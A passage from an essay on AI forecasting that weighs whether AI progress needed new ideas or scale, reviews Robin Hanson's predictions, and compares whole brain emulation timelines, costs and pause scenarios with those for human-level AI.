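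The premise that AI needed new ideas holds up quite well, at least for the period since 2008. The mistake was to infer that progress would therefore be slow. Many capable people with rapidly improving computers were looking for new ideas, and they found three or four important ones in about a dozen years.

These ideas were also smaller than the missing-insight camp had in mind. Adding an input back to an output is not a theory of intelligence, and a programmer can write the core of a transformer in a page or two. Hanson, who doubted that any grand theory would make AI easy, was closer to the truth on this point. But he also expected innovations to be specific to particular tasks, whereas variants of the same network now handle text, images, speech and programming. No respondent in the poll seems to have allowed for one method advancing so many subfields together.

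Whether insight or scale deserves more credit for deep learning depends partly on whether one counts ideas or costs. Extra computing would have achieved little without several new ideas, but nearly all the money went on computing, and the ideas survived because they made good use of it. The need for ideas matters more for a forecaster in 2008, because the curves that made scaling predictable did not exist yet.

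### Whether anyone could have scheduled it

A forecaster can expect new ideas to keep arriving without knowing what they will be, just as an insurer can expect fires without knowing whose house will burn down. The claim that ideas cannot be scheduled is therefore not very informative, though it is true in the sense that nobody in 2008 published a timetable that included the transformer.

Expert forecasts of AI progress had a mixed record. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date barely changed in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but moved to 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 specific milestones included since 2016 had moved later by 2023, so researchers had been too optimistic about some individual tasks even though the field as a whole surprised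 them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, made a rather good forecast in 2021. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* by guessing the most plausible next year, then the most plausible year after that, and so on. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the method had worked better than he expected. He was not confident in every detail, and when many people make forecasts, one good one may be partly luck. The scaling curves were also available by 2021. Forecasting became easier once the decisive ideas were known, as one would expect if the original argument were right.

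AI has recently started to supply ideas itself, which complicates the argument further. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about whether certain operations on infinite-dimensional spaces always leave some smaller space in place. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Mathematicians had looked for an answer for decades. Such a counterexample is a conceptual insight by any ordinary standard, and a company obtained it by building a larger machine.

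If that becomes normal, the contrast between engineering and insight will be much less useful for predicting timing, because more money and machines would then produce insights, which the argument assumed they could not. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI research, since a computer can check a proof but cannot check a research programme in the same way. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, so the exact figure deserves little trust, though even half as much would be a remarkable change in six months.

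### Whether ideas are still missing

The argument could still hold if deep learning has solved only the easier part of the problem and the rest needs another idea. Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, made the best-known version of this case. After spending more than a hundred hours building small tools from language models for his own work, he concluded that it was hard to get them to do ordinary human labour. He blamed their lack of continual learning. A new employee is of little use on the first day but improves for months by noticing mistakes and remembering what the boss likes. A language model can be corrected when it makes a mistake, but it usually won't retain the lesson in the next conversation.

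Sutton, whom people cite in favour of scale, agrees about the gap. He told Patel in 2025 that language models were a dead end because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* includes both men's views in its account of why many forecasts lengthened that year. The coding agents that appeared a few months later still could not learn on the job, so they did not refute these views, but they showed that a model could do much valuable work without this ability.

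By 2026, sceptics had mostly moved to different arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that a computer can verify and open-ended ones. This distinction fits what is known about training. Wiblin calls the amount of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. Code gives plenty of feedback because a program either runs or does not, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a company hired the right manager.

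In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a broader criticism. He thinks real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings, and he suspects that laboratories are producing a distorted kind. This is harder to test than the claim about verification, because a system that is superb at mathematics and poor at judging social situations is distorted by human standards but might also just be unfinished.

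At the other end of the range, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

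These two groups disagree less about what AI can do now than about how far its skills will carry over to other kinds of work. If abilities trained on checkable problems carry over to open-ended ones, or if AI researchers can be replaced mainly through checkable work, the AI Futures Project could be right within a year or so. If the abilities don't carry over, either someone must find a way for AI to learn from much less feedback, which sounds like an insight, or companies must laboriously collect human judgments about open-ended work, which sounds like engineering and could be slow. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting. He notes that programming is only part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of company researchers' time.

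Deep learning's record since 2012 gives some reason to doubt that any particular obstacle requires a new idea. People have repeatedly said that deep learning could not do something without one, and quite often a larger model with better training then did it. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, holds that recent gains have dramatically changed the timeline for AI's major effects, but still counts a number of persistent limitations. The earlier successes do not prove that the next obstacle will also yield to scaling, which has so far made the least progress on learning from sparse feedback over months. The forecasts for 2027 are at least specific enough that we will soon know if they are wrong, which was true of almost nothing in the older debate.

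### What Hanson has said since 2019

Hanson did not regard deep learning as a break with the past. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he compared the current boom with earlier ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s. In each, people saw striking demonstrations and thought human-level AI must be close. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, looked like an unusually large step, but not larger than others in 70 years of computing. He said that people with long experience could list the simplifications that made each demonstration possible, and that they all thought the field was not close to human-level AI.

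Hanson was more specific in Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast recorded when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were new. He argued that booms come roughly every 30 years and that this one was probably past its peak. He had analysed about 900 kinds of American job between 1999 and 2019 and found no increase in the rate of automation, and no change in which features of a job predicted it. That is respectable evidence about those 20 years, but the data end just before GPT-3 was released.

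Hanson also described what evidence would count against his view. If a new kind of computing were about to transform the economy, the price of the most suitable computers should rise sharply, and customers should pay for the products. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that products like GPT-3 would bring in less than $1 billion over about ten years.

Both signs have since appeared. Computing had been getting about 30 per cent cheaper each year for a decade, but the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Wiblin puts Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 at an annual rate of $47 billion, which amounts to Hanson's $1 billion about every eight days.

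Hanson's median forecast has shortened to about 2150, but this is a smaller change than it may seem. In a 2023 blog post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the economy to start growing enormously faster sometime "in the next few centuries". On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed whether full human-level AI could come in the next 60 to 90 years, and the possibility that innovation would pause for several centuries. He also said that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. This begins to answer Xu, because it implies that each extra unit of automation needs a multiple of the computing power that the last one needed.

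The measure he trusts most still supports his view. He would start to worry when the income going to computers and software rivals the income going to human workers. Wiblin puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $50 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the world economy. But that share would reach half after only about ten doublings, and in the first half of 2026 the two companies' revenue was growing fast enough to double three times a year. Such growth seldom lasts, and Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's growth had already slowed from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

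## Whether needing only engineering means arriving sooner

If the optimists are right that emulating a brain needs only engineering, people could plan emulation in a way that they could not plan AI. But emulation would not necessarily come first, because even an entirely predictable project can take a very long time.

Large tunnels often take decades even when they need only engineering. In 1947 an engineer sketched a long railway tunnel under the Gotthard massif in the Alps, and it opened in 2016. A new idea can come much faster. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. A team in Chicago had a reactor running nine years later.

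### Earliest dates and likely dates

Bostrom relied on this difference in *Superintelligence* when he ruled out emulation for the near future, because the machines it needed did not exist yet, but could not rule out AI. He imagined somebody writing a "seed AI" on an ordinary computer, a program able to improve itself to human level and beyond.

Emulation is easy to plan because we can list the machines it still needs, but it can't arrive before they are built. AI had no such list, so nobody could say how soon or how late it might come. Emulation research can also be slower, because a programmer can often test a good idea the same week, while a microscopist may have to raise money, order parts and build an instrument before collecting any data.

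Hanson's reasoning about a 200-year wait for a single idea also works for shorter waits, if the idea is again equally likely to come in any year. Suppose emulation will take exactly T years, and the average wait for the idea is m years. The chance that AI comes first is:

1 − e^(−T/m)

If T and m are both 40 years, AI has a 63 per cent chance of arriving first, even though the two waits are equal on average. This is because the wait for the idea has about an even chance of being shorter than 28 years, and a small chance of a very long wait raises the average to 40. If T stays at 40 years, emulation is more likely to arrive first only if the average wait for the idea is longer than about 58 years.

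This assumes that AI is finished as soon as somebody has the idea. If programmers need another 20 years to make it work, the idea has to come within the first 20 years for AI to arrive first, and the chance of that falls to 39 per cent. The formula also doesn't apply to Hanson's view that AI accumulates slowly. On that view, the project with less work left arrives first, and we can't tell which that is from the fact that one needs only engineering.

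Bostrom's scenario did not happen as he described it. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards, but the models of 2026 needed enormous data centres, so AI also turned out to have an engineering lead time. That lead time was fairly short because chip makers already had other customers and revenue from each better model helped fund the next.

### When emulation might arrive

In a recent Asimov Press forecast, Schons thinks an accurate, well-tested model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, could exist within three to eight years and would probably cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. If the mouse model also succeeds, a human one might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

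Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for the human. That would put the human model between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also seems to assume in the human budget that prices will fall, since he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

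Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without a particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals. Strictly speaking, such a model would not be an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, broadly accepts his dates but takes them to describe a brain whose synapses never change. Schons, however, lists plasticity among the requirements for any viable emulation. If the memo is right about what he expects by the late 2040s, that model could not learn and would not amount to human-level AI.

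Neuroscientists as a group are much more cautious. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them, most of whom had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. The median respondent gave a human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075, an even chance by about 2125 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. Even for the worm, the median date for an even chance was 2045, which is close to Schons's date for a human.

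The stricter definition probably explains part of this gap, and Schons also assumes that somebody pays for the work. The survey has weaknesses too, since only about 8 per cent of the people it reached replied, and they had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125.

The estimate Mandelbaum cited, an even chance of brain emulation by 2064, falls in between. Sandberg (2014) reached it in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* by running a model many times with randomly varied assumptions. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to expect the first human-level AI to come from something other than brain emulation.

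| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, median | Not given | Not given | 2064 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, even chance | Worm, 2045 | 2065 | About 2125 |
| Schons, optimistic | Fly or young fish, 2029 to 2034 | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Alexander had found that Hanson's case lacked the neuroscientists' view, which the survey supplies. Their estimates are very close to Hanson's guess of roughly a century, so his forecast for emulation holds up better than his critics might have expected.

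Hanson's forecast for AI, around 2150, is the outlier. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a date of 2047, almost 80 years before the neuroscientists' date of 2125 for a human emulation. Emulation comes first only if one combines the neuroscientists' date with an AI date about as late as Hanson's. Schons's optimistic date for emulation would roughly tie with the AI researchers' date, but several forecasters now expect AI much sooner than 2047.

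### How AI could speed up emulation

AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps, and more capable AI could take over much of the rest. Schons expects this to help less than people familiar with recent AI progress might think. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which cannot be rushed because of the chemistry and physics involved. Some of the skill can also be learned only through years of laboratory practice.

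Suppose a 20-year project consists of 12 years of laboratory work and 8 years of computing and analysis. AI that did the computing and analysis instantly would still leave 12 years of laboratory work. Researchers could shorten the project further only by running more of that work in parallel or finding a way to do without it.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a scenario in which human-level AI arrives tomorrow and soon becomes superintelligent, so that software, analysis and experimental design are no longer obstacles. It estimates that emulation would still take at least about a year, and quite possibly several, because three physical steps must happen in sequence.

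The laboratory must first find the update rules, especially those for learning. Technicians grow human neurons of each type from stem cells, and the neurons take one to three months to mature enough to use. The technicians stimulate a neuron in a chosen way, fix it with chemicals at a chosen moment and measure the molecules inside. The measurement destroys the cell, so each neuron shows only one moment of the process. One batch of neurons could supply the rules and a second could test them, which would take three to six months. If the work needs three or four batches, it would take six to twelve months.

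The next step is to scan a whole mouse brain, build an emulation and compare its behaviour with a mouse's. This takes two to four months if little goes wrong, and correcting a mistake adds weeks or months. Nobody would want to skip this step, because a team that scanned a person and later found it had not recorded an important protein could not go back for the missing data.

Scanning the human brain takes another two to four months. Technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block needs four or five days of embedding, swelling, staining and imaging. Finishing in a year would need about 16,000 of the fast, high-resolution light microscopes that nobody has built yet, or about 64,000 to finish in three months.

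Together the three steps would take 7 to 20 months. The memo's author considers more than a year realistic, but thinks six months might be possible if simulations replaced most of the experiments, everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment.

The minimum time is more trustworthy than the total because it depends on how fast neurons mature. Nobody has worked out the full update rules for even one type of neuron, so the number of measurements needed is a guess. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its author used Claude for much of the arithmetic and describes the estimates as rough.

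A superintelligent AI might also find a way to scan a brain without slicing it. The author doubts it, because the scanner has to record details about 15 nanometres across throughout the entire brain, which amounts to petabytes of information. The best methods for living brains either can't resolve details that small or can't reach deep enough. This argument is reasonable for the methods people have thought of, but rather weak for what a superintelligent AI could invent.

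If emulation arrives in this way, AI will have supplied both the engineering and any insight researchers lacked. People who mainly want emulations to exist would welcome that. But it would reverse the order Hanson expected, and human-level AI would already be doing much of the work that emulations were supposed to do.

The first emulations would also be too expensive to compete for that work. According to the memo, running one would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, roughly the memo's upper limit, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper every year, the gap would take about ten years to close. Hanson's scenario depends on cheap emulations, so the first ones would have to arrive well before human-level AI.

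### How brain research could speed up AI

Brain research could also help AI arrive sooner. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that programmers already knew a few of the brain's methods, such as reinforcement learning and layered processing of perception. If only a few more basic principles remained to be found, someone could combine them into a "neuromorphic" AI that borrowed from biology without copying it in detail. He therefore expected emulation projects to lead to this kind of AI before an emulation.

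This seems to conflict with his claim, in the same article, that emulation needs no deep new theory. A team that copied a brain without understanding it would have no principles to pass on. Both claims can be true if the data collected for copying also help people understand the brain. Other people could then study the maps and recordings, even if the emulation team never did.

The 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* develops Bostrom's warning. Some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record or model than others, so researchers will be able to emulate some aspects of it long before they can emulate all of it. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would be one such partial emulation. According to the post, AI companies would be better at exploiting these results than the scientists who produced them.

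The author argues that trying to avoid this by copying without analysing anything would fail in practice, because researchers have to test their methods on small pieces of brain and build partial models along the way. They may also train artificial neural networks to replace parts they can't measure, which tends to make the system more capable without making it much more human. Even a team that managed to do nothing but copy would create tools that worked on a small piece of cortex well before they worked on a whole brain.

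There is little evidence of this so far. The post's author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI, and says this is because neuroscience has not progressed very far. That is plausible, but it means past experience can hardly count against the argument.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* does rely on past experience. From a review of the main innovations in deep learning, it estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress on average, with zero as the most likely figure. At that rate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. But an average based on the past gives little weight to a rare, important discovery. The paper also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that brain research reveals something that speeds up AI by five years, which gives an expected gain of one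 year per decade. The paper calls this generous, but the difference between the two figures shows how much depends on whether AI still lacks an idea that the brain could provide.

Some investors think it does. The start-up Flourish, led by Thomas Reardon, wants to use ideas from the brain to build AI that needs much less electricity. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that it was seeking that valuation in April 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that it had raised $500 million by June. The memo puts worldwide funding for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised more than the whole field would receive in 15 years at that rate. Flourish has yet to show that its approach works, but it would clearly have a use for better data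 on how brains learn.

However, brain research is no longer necessary for AI to arrive before emulation. In 2014, Bostrom could reasonably regard it as one of the likelier sources of the ideas AI still lacked. Since then, AI has advanced very quickly while taking little from neuroscience, so emulation would not gain much time even if AI stopped getting ideas from neuroscience altogether.

### Funding and a pause on AI

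The best reply for emulation is that which technology arrives first depends on choices people have not yet made. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. If emulation really needs only engineering, what it lacks is money, and Schons's figure of tens of billions of dollars for a human brain would be a small part of one year's AI spending.

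This is a strong argument that emulation could come much sooner than it otherwise would, but a weaker one that it could still come first. The memo's author agrees that AI-scale spending would change the dates considerably, but points out that such a small field could not use even $1 billion quickly, because training new researchers and setting up new laboratories takes years. If human-level AI is less than five years away, the author expects the extra money to make almost no difference.

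Investors also have good reason to wait. Zanichelli and colleagues think a proven emulation of a worm, fish or fly will be important for justifying the cost of mammalian projects. On Schons's schedule, that proof is three to eight years away, so the largest investments would probably arrive in the 2030s. To prepare, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend specialised start-ups and non-profits with reliable long-term funding, since university laboratories are not well suited to building one large production line.

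Governments could instead slow AI down. Emulation would then need less time than the pause lasted, and the memo offers a simple way to think about this. If a pause has the same chance h of collapsing in every period, the chance that it lasts T periods is roughly:

e^(−hT)

Suppose governments stopped AI short of human level today, and emulation took until 2048 even with good funding. A pause with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting those 22 years. If the chance of collapse were 10 per cent each year, the pause would have about a one in nine chance of lasting that long.

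A pause that began after human-level AI arrived would be far easier to sustain for long enough, because AI could help develop emulation, which might then take only a year or two. If the pause had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years. Emulations could then arrive before superintelligent AI, though still after human-level AI. The memo's author guesses that there is only a 10 per cent chance that politics would allow such a pause, even if emulations were useful for safety.

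A pause meant to let emulation arrive first would also have to cover brain-inspired AI. If governments restricted large language models but not neuroscience, companies that still wanted to build AI would have a strong reason to move into brain research, and the emulation projects would be producing the data they needed.
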